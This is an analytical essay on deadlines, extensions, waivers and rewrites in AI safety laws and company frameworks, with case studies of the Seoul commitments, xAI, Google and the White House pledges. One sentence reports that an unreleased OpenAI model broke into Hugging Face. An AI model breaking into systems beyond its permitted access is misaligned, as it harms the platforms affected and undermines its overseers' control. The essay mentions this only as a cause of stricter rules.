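# Deadlines, Extensions, Waivers and Permitted Shortfalls in AI Safety Rules and Commitments

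## What forms can leeway on a safety duty take?

Rules on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) may require a developer to report an accident within a certain number of days, test its models every few months, or hold back a model whose abilities pass a stated threshold. Some of these rules are laws, some are technical standards, and many are policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. Most allow some leeway, which means permission, given in advance or afterward, to meet a duty later or less fully than its text requires.

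Leeway is common outside AI, as when tax offices extend filing dates or traffic police ignore a driver who is two kilometres an hour over the limit. It deserves closer attention in AI because the technology can change a great deal between the drafting of a rule and its first deadline, and because the company that owes a duty often also judges whether the duty has been met.

### The laws and policies

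Two of the most important instruments here are laws. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds companies that supply or use AI systems in the European Union. An accompanying code of practice covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act, whose duties apply whether or not a company signs. The other law, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

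The remaining instruments are voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies stating which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

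The AI company Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), sets out how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and Anthropic calls it voluntary in the opening line. Its counterpart at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development.

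SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable in court. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The statute lists the topics, such as how the developer sets its thresholds, and the developer decides the content. The California Legislature (2025), in its analysis of the bill, lists failure to comply with one's own framework among the grounds for a civil penalty. The Attorney General enforces the penalty, and Morrison Foerster put the maximum at $1 million per violation.

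A company's enforceable safety document may not be its best-known one. Anthropic leaves legal requirements that exceed or differ from the RSP to separate documents, and names SB 53 as an example. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to cover SB 53 and the EU code, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider practices, including those that go beyond legal requirements. A company can therefore keep a stricter voluntary text alongside a looser binding one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays this accusation from Nathan Calvin, a critic who calls Anthropic's compliance framework the weaker of its two texts and finds nothing binding in it on models used inside the company. This is a secondhand account of one critic's reading, but both companies describe the split between documents themselves, so it helps to check which document contains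 a given promise.

### The parts of a duty

Take an invented duty: a developer must report a serious incident to the regulator within 15 days. Real laws contain close relatives of it.

A safety duty has seven parts. For example, a rule might require a developer to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The developer owes the duty, the report is the required act, the incident is the trigger, and day 15 is the deadline. Compliance is measured by comparing the date on the report with the day the developer learnt of the incident. A breach has a consequence, such as a fine, and somebody has the power to change any of the other six parts.

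The one-sentence version of the duty leaves several of these undefined, including whether the 15 days run from the incident or from its discovery, and what makes an incident serious. Gaps like these give a company leeway that nobody decided to grant. SB 53, for example, requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so a developer that considers its edit immaterial owes no justification.

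A further problem is that, under a company's own policy, the company usually does the measuring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage of a model's life. An internal advisory group may review the findings, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The reviewers, the advisory group and the committee all belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

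The power to change a rule is also a form of leeway, though readers can easily overlook it. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, a state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Changing the statute still takes a vote of the legislature. Anthropic, by contrast, can change its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) without any outside party's agreement. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body. Anthropic promises to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and to log the differences.

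### One late report under each form of leeway

Suppose the invented duty applies from 1 January. A developer learns of a serious incident on 1 March, so its report is due on 16 March. It files on 20 March, 19 days after learning of the incident. With no leeway, the report is four days late and the developer pays the fine.

A **grace period** is a time after a duty takes effect when breaches carry no penalty. If the legislature sets one that runs to 30 June, a developer that files a report late but before that date faces no penalty, though the report is still late and anyone who knows the dates can tell.

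An **extension** is a decision that moves a deadline later. If the regulator moves this deadline from 16 to 31 March, the same report is on time. Extensions are easy to confuse with grace periods because the developer pays nothing under either, but only a grace period leaves a breach on the record. An extension can also delay the start of the whole duty, say to the following January, in which case the developer owes no report on the March incident.

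A **waiver** is a decision that a duty does not apply to a named party or case, usually for a limited time. If the regulator had exempted this developer until the end of the year, no report would be due. A waiver is worse for the public than a delay because the public may never get the information.

Two further terms describe distances from a limit. Let *t* be the number of days between discovery and report, and let *L* be the limit, here 15. With no adjustment, a report complies if *t* ≤ *L*. A **tolerance margin** is the distance past a limit within which a result still counts as compliant. With a margin *m*, a report complies if *t* ≤ *L* + *m*, so a two-day margin allows a report on day 17 but not on day 19. A **safety buffer** is a margin on the cautious side, which requires the duty-holder to act before the limit. With a buffer *b*, a report complies if *t* ≤ *L* − *b*, so a three-day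 buffer means filing by day 12.

A buffer makes a safety limit stricter, so removing one creates leeway without changing the limit itself. Anthropic's first RSP called for a sixfold buffer, meant to leave room between the models it tested and a dangerous threshold as models grew. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer (Anthropic, 2026). The next version of the policy dropped the number and asked for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect capabilities. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise figure, which may well be right. But an informal estimate gives outsiders much less to check than a factor of six, which they can verify at least in principle.

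A **cure period** is a set time in which a party told of a breach can fix it and avoid a penalty. Suppose the regulator writes to the developer about an overdue report on 18 March and allows ten days to file it. The developer files it two days later and isn't fined. However, the regulator still lacked the information while the report was late, so a cure period makes more sense for duties where content matters more than speed.

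**Forbearance** is a regulator's choice not to enforce a duty that still applies. For example, a regulator may notice that a report is late and take no action. A regulator can announce forbearance in advance or practise it silently. Outsiders cannot tell silent forbearance from a failure to notice the breach.

Whoever grants leeway can require an **interim safeguard**, a protective measure that the duty-holder takes until it meets the full duty. For example, the regulator might grant the extension to 31 March only if the developer sends a one-page warning within two days.

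### Rewriting the duty

Rewriting the rule is also a form of leeway, though it is easy to miss. After the late report of 20 March, for example, whoever controls the rule could change "15 days" to "30 days". That report would still be late under the old text, but the next one like it would be on time, and someone who read only the new rule would not learn that anyone had missed the old deadline. Unlike an extension, which moves one deadline, a rewrite changes every future deadline. It can also narrow what counts as "serious" or make the reporting period start later.

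In its October 2024 review of the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the delay had produced better tests and that the longer interval would avoid rushed ones. The miss was trivial, the explanation is plausible, and outsiders know about the delay because Anthropic disclosed it, but the company that missed the deadline was also the one that extended it.

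Many rewrites of safety rules give developers no extra leeway, and some make a rule stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had already made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. There is also a case for loosening a rule openly. GovAI, a research centre, argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it will not follow. But it also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

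A reader can tell these cases apart when the old text is kept. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves former safety goals in their original wording. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards that would match or beat the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. A reader can check that date against the deadline, but has to rely on the company's own comparison to judge whether the method met the goal.

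The table sets out, for the invented duty, who decides on each form and what remains visible from outside.

| Form | Who decides | What an outsider can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | The lawmaker, in advance and for everyone | Whether the report came late, if the filing date is public |
| Extension | Whoever controls the deadline | Punctuality against the new date, and against the old one if it stays on record |
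| Waiver | The regulator, usually on request | That the waiver exists, if the regulator publishes it; perhaps nothing about the incident |
| Tolerance margin | The regulator or a standards body | Whether the report fell within the margin, if both the margin and the filing date are public |
| Safety buffer | The lawmaker, or the company for itself | Whether the report came early enough, if the buffer is a published number |
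| Cure period | The lawmaker sets the length; the regulator's notice starts it | Whether the repair came in time, if the notice is public |
| Forbearance | The regulator, often case by case | That no penalty followed; the reason only if the regulator gives one |
| Rewriting | The legislature for a law, the company for its own policy | The miss and the change, if the old text and the filing date survive |

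### A test of credible accountability

Scholars of public administration largely agree on what accountability is. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor answers to, such as a regulator, a court or the public. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into much the same steps and adds that consequences can be positive as well as negative.

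Adapted to safety duties, this gives a test in three parts. Accountability is credible when:

1. outsiders can tell whether the duty-holder met the duty;
2. the duty-holder must explain a failure;
3. a consequence follows.

The first part makes explicit an assumption in Bovens's definition, that a forum can judge only what it can see. It also matters which outsiders are meant. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the California Legislature exempted those reports from the state's public records law. An official there can see that a report came on day 19, but a journalist cannot demand to see the report.

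A published grace period passes the first part, can pass the second, and suspends the third until a known date. Silent forbearance can fail all three. The RSP does reasonably well on the first part for changes to its text, because it has a changelog, and Anthropic also promises a third-party review of its procedural compliance about once a year. It is weakest on the third, because no outsider can impose a penalty under a voluntary policy. SB 53 adds a penalty, but ties it to a text that the developer wrote and may rewrite, provided it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

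## Why might leeway strengthen accountability, and why might it weaken it?

The threat of a penalty changes what a company does only if the company expects to pay. Critics of leeway argue that each extension weakens that expectation, until companies start counting on the next one. Defenders argue that a regulator who shows some leniency learns more and gets better work than one who relies on threats alone. Both arguments predate AI regulation and draw mostly on other fields, such as banking and government agencies, so how well they apply to AI is an open question.

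### Why a threat may lapse when the date arrives

Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never build levees there. People who believed this would stay away. But people can see that the government will want to protect any houses that are built, so they build, and the government pays for the levees after all. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) used this example to show that a government can make the best available choice at every step and still end up worse off than if it had bound itself to a rule in advance. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

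The general argument has two periods, and it applies to a compliance deadline as follows. Firms first decide how much to prepare, *x*₁. When the deadline arrives, the regulator decides how strictly to enforce it, π₂, and firms respond with some later action, *x*₂. Let *S* be the benefit to society. A regulator who decides on the day chooses π₂ so that

(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂π₂) + ∂*S*/∂π₂ = 0.

In words, the regulator picks the strictness that does the most good given the preparation that firms have already done. The best plan made in advance adds one more term to the left side:

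(∂*x*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)].

Here ∂*x*₁/∂π₂ is the effect of expected strictness on early preparation, and the bracket is the value of that preparation. On the day of the deadline, the regulator can no longer influence early preparation, so the term drops out. If strictness encourages preparation and preparation is valuable, the regulator ends up too lenient.

The problem can arise even when the regulator is neither weak nor corrupt. Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that policymakers need not be stupid or evil, and that firms need not forecast perfectly, since partial predictability is enough. They recommend simple rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them, and they want the rules to be slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggest that Congress could pass rules on taxes and the money supply that take effect only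 after two years. In a field like AI, a delay that long can make a rule's technical content obsolete. The exception for emergencies is also awkward, because an industry that isn't ready for its deadline can look a lot like an emergency.

The argument applies only to leeway that a regulator decides on late, after seeing how many firms are unready. A rule can instead include leeway from the outset, such as a six-month grace period or an extension that applies automatically if a technical standard comes out late. Firms can plan around both, and the regulator has nothing to reconsider when the deadline arrives.

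*The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes a related problem in firms that spend more than they earn. A firm's budget constraint is "soft" when somebody else, typically the state, will cover the excess through subsidies, tax exemptions or cheap credit. The constraint gets softer as the firm becomes more confident of a rescue, and Kornai argued that this softness makes firms less responsive to prices and less efficient. If an extension is like a subsidy, a deadline can be soft before any regulator has moved it, because firms expect that one will.

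Regulators are more likely to rescue firms when many are in trouble at once. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) model two banks that each choose which of two industries to invest in. If one bank fails, the other can buy it and little is lost. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who run banks less well, so the regulator may find it cheaper to rescue both. The banks foresee this and invest in the same industry, which makes them more likely to fail together. The regulator could discourage this by taking a large share of any rescued bank from its owners. But owners left with too small a stake choose worse projects, so there is a limit to how much the regulator can take.

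In this model, small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large banks do. A large bank gains by surviving and buying a small one, while a small bank usually cannot buy a large one and does better by failing alongside it. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite evidence from before the debt crisis of 1982–84, when regional American banks followed 24 large banks in lending to poorer countries. They also accept that banks herd for other reasons, such as managers protecting their reputations, and that the data do not yet show which reason matters most.

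AI deadlines are loosely similar. If one developer misses a deadline, the regulator can order its product off the market and customers can turn to competitors. If nearly every developer misses it, the same order would leave customers with almost no products to use. A small company that sees the market leaders unprepared can therefore reasonably guess that the deadline will be postponed. The closest equivalent to taking shares from the owners is to grant an extension only if the company accepts a burden, such as an interim safeguard.

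### What leeway can buy

Strict enforcement can also go badly. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, criticised American regulation of business for being more adversarial in tone than regulation elsewhere, yet often ineffective. They proposed combining persuasion with sanctions. A regulator starts with advice and warnings, moves up to fines if the firm does not respond, and keeps the harshest measures, such as withdrawing a licence, for firms that continue to resist. People usually draw this as a pyramid, because most cases should end near the bottom. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, pair the pyramid with "tit for tat", a strategy from game theory of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move.

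Trying persuasion before penalties could strengthen accountability. A firm that misunderstood its duty gets help, and the regulator can reserve its inspectors and lawyers for firms that knowingly breached theirs. A firm that ignores a warning can't plead ignorance later. But persuasion works only while the firm believes that the regulator will escalate, and Kydland and Prescott expect that belief to fail. Persuasion also requires repeated chances to see how the firm responds. A regulator can warn a developer about a late report and check whether the next one is on time, but it gets no second chance after a catastrophic accident. And officials who keep forgiving small breaches may stop seeing them as breaches, which sociologists call normalization of deviance.

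Leniency can also encourage violators to report themselves, which gives the authority information. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how much an authority should reduce the penalty for those who do. Let *s* be the full penalty and *p* the probability that the authority detects an unreported violation. A violator who stays silent expects to pay *ps*, so one who cares only about expected cost will report if the reduced penalty *r* is no more than *ps*. The authority does best to set *r* equal to *ps*.

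Suppose the fine for a breach is $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, and the authority has a 20% chance of detecting a concealed breach. A company that conceals one expects to pay $200,000 on average. If the authority charges $200,000 or slightly less to companies that come forward, reporting costs them no more than concealment. Despite the large discount, deterrence is unchanged, because a company deciding whether to commit the breach faces the same expected cost as before. The authority also has fewer companies to examine. If 30 of 100 companies commit the breach and report it, examining a fifth of the other 70 takes 14 examinations instead of 20. Early reports of some breaches, such as toxic spills, also let others limit the damage.

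The size of the discount matters. At $500,000 nobody in this example would report, and if the authority forgave the fine entirely, companies could breach the rule without paying anything. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small. They also noted that some violators don't know they have broken a rule, and others know their chance of detection is unusually low.

That last problem could be serious in AI, where a company often runs the only tests that would reveal a breach. If the chance of detection is 2%, the penalty for self-reporting must fall to just $20,000 to induce it. Leniency for self-reporting therefore cannot replace inspection, because the threat of detection makes the offer attractive. Unlike an extension, though, the discount does not change the duty or its deadline.

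The remaining argument for leeway is that good work takes time. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) studied the deadlines that Congress and the courts set for American government agencies. Deadlines made agencies act only modestly faster. Agencies working to a deadline were also more likely to issue "interim final" rules, which skip the usual public comment beforehand, and many courts excused them for it. Gersen and O'Connell warn that deadlines can lower the quality of decisions and pull staff away from work without deadlines. Anthropic gave a similar reason for lengthening the interval between its evaluations.

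*Racing the clock*, a study of deadlines in lawmaking, reaches a similar conclusion about speed and adds that deadlines can encourage brinkmanship when missing them has severe consequences. Sylvester (2024) reports that agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, and *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) describes such failures as regular.

Gersen and O'Connell also think that deadlines can make a reluctant agency more accountable by pushing it to act. Supporters of company safety frameworks make the same claim about the frameworks when they call them "forcing functions". But when an agency fails to act, a court can usually do little more than set another deadline, whereas a company may have to pay a fine. The trade-off between speed and quality probably carries over to AI testing, but how much an extra month improves quality will depend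 on the test.

### A small model of an expected extension

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. A firm must decide whether to prepare for a deadline. Preparing costs 10. Being unready costs 30 if the deadline holds and nothing if it moves, and the firm thinks that it will move with probability *q*. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 30(1 − *q*). The firm prepares only if

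10 < 30(1 − *q*), which means only if *q* < 2/3.

| Probability that the deadline moves (*q*) | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | Prepare |
| 0.3 | 21 | Prepare |
| 0.6 | 12 | Prepare |
| 0.7 | 9 | Wait |
| 1 | 0 | Wait |

The probability *q* plays the same role as the chance of a rescue in Kornai's account. Below two thirds, a rise in *q* has no visible effect. A regulator could hint at an extension several times while firms kept preparing, and then one more hint could make them all stop preparing.

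Raising the penalty helps only if firms still expect the regulator to impose it. Suppose the penalty doubles to 60, but firms conclude that the regulator will be reluctant to impose it, so *q* rises from 0.6 to 0.85. The expected penalty for waiting then falls from 12 to 9, and firms stop preparing.

Acharya and Yorulmazer's argument suggests that *q* should depend on how many firms are unready. In the simplest version, *q* equals the share of firms that are unready, and there are so many firms that no single one changes that share much. If every firm prepares, *q* is 0, and a firm that waited would save 10 but expect to pay 30. If no firm prepares, *q* is 1, so a firm that waits pays nothing, and one that prepared would waste 10. Both outcomes are stable because no firm gains by acting differently from the rest.

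The tipping point between them is two thirds of firms unready, where preparing and waiting cost the same. If 70 firms out of 100 are unready, waiting costs 9 and preparing costs 10, so some of the other 30 stop preparing, which makes an extension more likely. If 60 are unready, waiting costs 12, and the unready firms start to prepare. The same industry under the same rule can therefore end up entirely ready or entirely unready, depending on what firms believe about each other. A regulator who publishes a survey showing that most firms are behind, hoping to spur them on, might lead more of them to wait. Firms also pay nothing when none of them prepares and 10 each when all do, so they have a reason to publicize how unready they are.

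In the model, an extension permanently removes the cost of preparing, which overstates the temptation to wait. Usually the firm still has to prepare for the later date. Suppose delay reduces the cost of preparing from 10 to 9. Waiting then has an expected cost of 9*q* + 30(1 − *q*), and the firm prepares now as long as *q* is below 20/21, or about 95%. On these numbers, an extension that everyone believes to be the last does little damage unless it is almost certain. The danger grows when firms expect further extensions, or expect lawmakers to reduce the duty before it applies.

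The model also leaves out harm to third parties. Firms save money when none of them prepares, but if the duty exists to prevent accidents, other people carry the risk in the meantime. The model doesn't show whether the saving is worth that risk. It also leaves out a good reason to wait, since a firm that prepares before the technical standards are ready may have to do the work twice. Real firms also have different costs, so some would give up earlier than others and the collapse would be more gradual.

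### Telling the two views apart

If the critics are right, firms should slow their preparation as soon as an extension looks likely, which may be months before anyone grants it. If the defenders are right, firms should keep working and use the extra time to do the job better. This is hard to check because slow preparation can cause an extension as well as result from one. A useful test would compare a firm's pace before and after the first credible talk of delay, ideally alongside similar firms whose deadline did not move.

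The two views also differ on whether extensions repeat. A regulator who moves a date because a standard is missing should have no reason to move it again once the standard exists, but one who moves it because firms are unready gives them a reason to be unready next time. Sylvester's example of a long delay is the REAL ID Act, a 2005 American law on identity documents whose enforcement date ended up 17 years after the first deadline, though one case shows only that such delays can happen. Even a string of extensions would be weak evidence for the critics if the same outside obstacle explained all of them.

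The defenders of leeway have their best chance of being proved right on disclosure. If leniency for self-reporting works, firms should report more once a regulator offers it, including breaches that inspectors would probably have missed. A higher count could just mean more breaches, so the regulator would also need to inspect some of the firms that reported nothing. The timing of reports can also help show why firms come forward. Acharya and Yorulmazer discuss earlier research in which banks that expect a joint rescue hide their bad loans and then reveal their losses together. A cluster of simultaneous admissions shortly before a deadline would fit that pattern, whereas a firm that comes forward early and alone is probably responding to the leniency.

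## Are dated voluntary promises kept, in AI and elsewhere?

A company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine, so its reason to meet a promised date is mainly reputation. AI companies have made several such promises since 2023, and outsiders have tracked whether some of them were kept. Of the twenty companies that promised a safety framework by February 2025, at most half had a finished one by then. Software vendors have a far better record. They fix nearly all the flaws that Google's researchers find in their products within about three months, because after that Google publishes the details.

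### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by ETO AGORA, 2024) in May 2024 promised to publish their frameworks, focused on severe risks, "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit opened almost nine months later, on 10 February 2025. The commitments allowed the companies to change their methods later if they explained the changes publicly, but did not allow them to extend the deadline.

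This promise is unusually easy to check because it specifies a document, a subject and a deadline. METR listed the frameworks as companies published them. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had eleven entries in early 2025, including a draft from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. METR's December 2025 count included a twelfth framework, from NVIDIA, and by then xAI had finished its own. The twenty signatories therefore stood as follows.

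| Position on METR's lists | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework by early 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 10 |
| Draft in early 2025, final version in August | xAI | 1 |
| Framework added later in 2025 | NVIDIA | 1 |
| Related document that METR does not count as a full framework | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

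In the two partial cases, METR notes, IBM summarised its existing governance practices, while Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

NVIDIA has a better excuse than xAI because it was one of four companies that joined after the Seoul summit. Officials added them to the public list only on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Of the original sixteen companies, nine had a finished framework in early 2025, xAI had a draft, IBM and Samsung had partial documents, and four had nothing.

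The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, marked the same sixteen companies more severely. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the best grade, a B-. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion, but they cover whether each framework contained what the company had promised, whereas METR recorded whether a framework existed. Meta appears on METR's list and also among The Midas Project's failures.

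A company can therefore meet the deadline with a thin document. METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that only nine included capability thresholds (those from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA did not) and only eight included conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the same twelve companies a median score of about 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score only 54%. Many of the commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them.

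During 2026, critics shifted their focus from missing frameworks to commitments that companies had removed from existing ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the July edition of the AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. All four had published frameworks in time for the French summit, so a list of companies that met that deadline would not show these later changes.

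The institute has campaigned for years for drastic action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, so companies may reasonably dispute the grades. Mistral, which got a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models openly.

### How xAI missed its own date

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a document that committed it to very little. In a draft dated 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened, xAI (2025) said it expected the framework to apply to future models "not currently in development". Every limit in it was a placeholder. For a test of practical virology skills, for instance, xAI wrote "X% (e.g. 15%)". The company planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May.

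That date passed without a new version, as The Midas Project pointed out and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported. The deadline could also be read as 20 May, because xAI (2025) had issued a second draft, dated 20 February, with the same sentence about three months. A company that promises something "within three months" gains time whenever it reissues the promise, and this is less noticeable than changing a stated date such as "10 May".

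The finished framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after the first of these deadlines and 92 days after the second. If a draft doesn't count, it is fair to measure from the French summit, which makes the framework more than six months late. Gallagher's article on The Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, uses the six-month figure.

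xAI kept releasing models in the meantime. In July it launched Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described. Critics would have struggled to show that this broke the framework. xAI had only a draft, and the draft covered only models whose development had not begun in February.

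Defenders of leeway could reply that a late framework may be a better one, and in some respects xAI's was. The final text sets an actual limit on dangerous knowledge by requiring a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before xAI deploys it. It also details the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that xAI's models should refuse to help with. But the draft had suggested "<50%" as an example of a limit on lying in a test of honesty, and six months later the final limit was the same. None of the ten other placeholders became an actual limit, so the extra time seems to have produced some new work but not the work the draft had described.

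xAI was more punctual when the deadline was a legal one. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December 2025, adding a statement that it complied with the law. xAI (2026) followed with another version, effective 30 June. The comparison is a little unfair to the voluntary promise, since by December xAI had a finished text to adapt, and the claim of compliance is its own. Still, the company missed a date that it had chosen for itself by three months, and was ready two days early for one with a penalty attached.

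### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's name for a short report on a model's abilities, limits and safety). Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

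Google put off the fuller documents again. It said in the card that a technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Google decides when a model becomes generally available, so it controlled when the technical report fell due. The promise of a dangerous capabilities report was even weaker, because it wasn't tied to any date or event. Google last updated the card on 27 June 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

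In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The lawmakers had good reason to complain that people were using Google's model before they could read about its risks. Their claim that Google had missed a deadline was weaker. The Seoul commitments set a date for the safety framework, which Google had published, but no date for reporting on a particular model. Google was late by industry custom, which other companies had also broken. Fortune noted that OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card.

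A dispute in February 2026 concerned whether a model update had triggered Google's commitment to run new evaluations. Google's framework calls for them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports that when The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done additional evaluations and found the model safe to launch.

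A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, users had the model for seven days before Google published an evaluation. The inference is plausible, but Gallagher is a critic of Google, and no outside body had the power to investigate the company and check.

### Why an undated promise can't be late

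If a company promises to act by date *d* and acts on date *t*, it is late by *t* − *d* days. If it never named a date, its delay can't be calculated, and a company that has done nothing can always say it still intends to act. If the promise is vague, *t* can't be determined, because nobody can tell which action would have fulfilled it.

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had both problems. Seven companies signed in July of that year, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The companies promised to start immediately and continue until regulation covered the same issues, but they set no deadlines for completing any of the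 work.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, therefore could not measure lateness, so they checked whether companies had published evidence of doing what they had promised. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. For each of the sixteen companies, they searched for documents that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company earned one point for each indicator with sufficient evidence and none otherwise, and its score is its share of the 30 points.

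The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. The early signers had a little longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, signing may have changed little.

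The companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give this average as 22.9% elsewhere in the paper, but only the lower figure fits their other results. The sixteen companies could each earn one point on each of three indicators, for a total of 48. Eleven earned none, three earned two each, and the other two earned at most two each, so the total cannot exceed 10 points, or 21%.

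The original wording of the commitments made scoring hard. For example, the companies had committed "generally" to protecting children without saying what that involved. Meta earned the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three quarters. The group settled the rest by discussion. If two careful readers of the same documents disagree on a quarter of the scores, a company accused of breaking a commitment will usually have a defence.

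Even the scope of the commitments was unclear. In July 2023 they covered models more powerful than any on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Under the July wording, a company some way behind its competitors could release new models for years without the commitments covering any of them.

### What scoring by public disclosure misses

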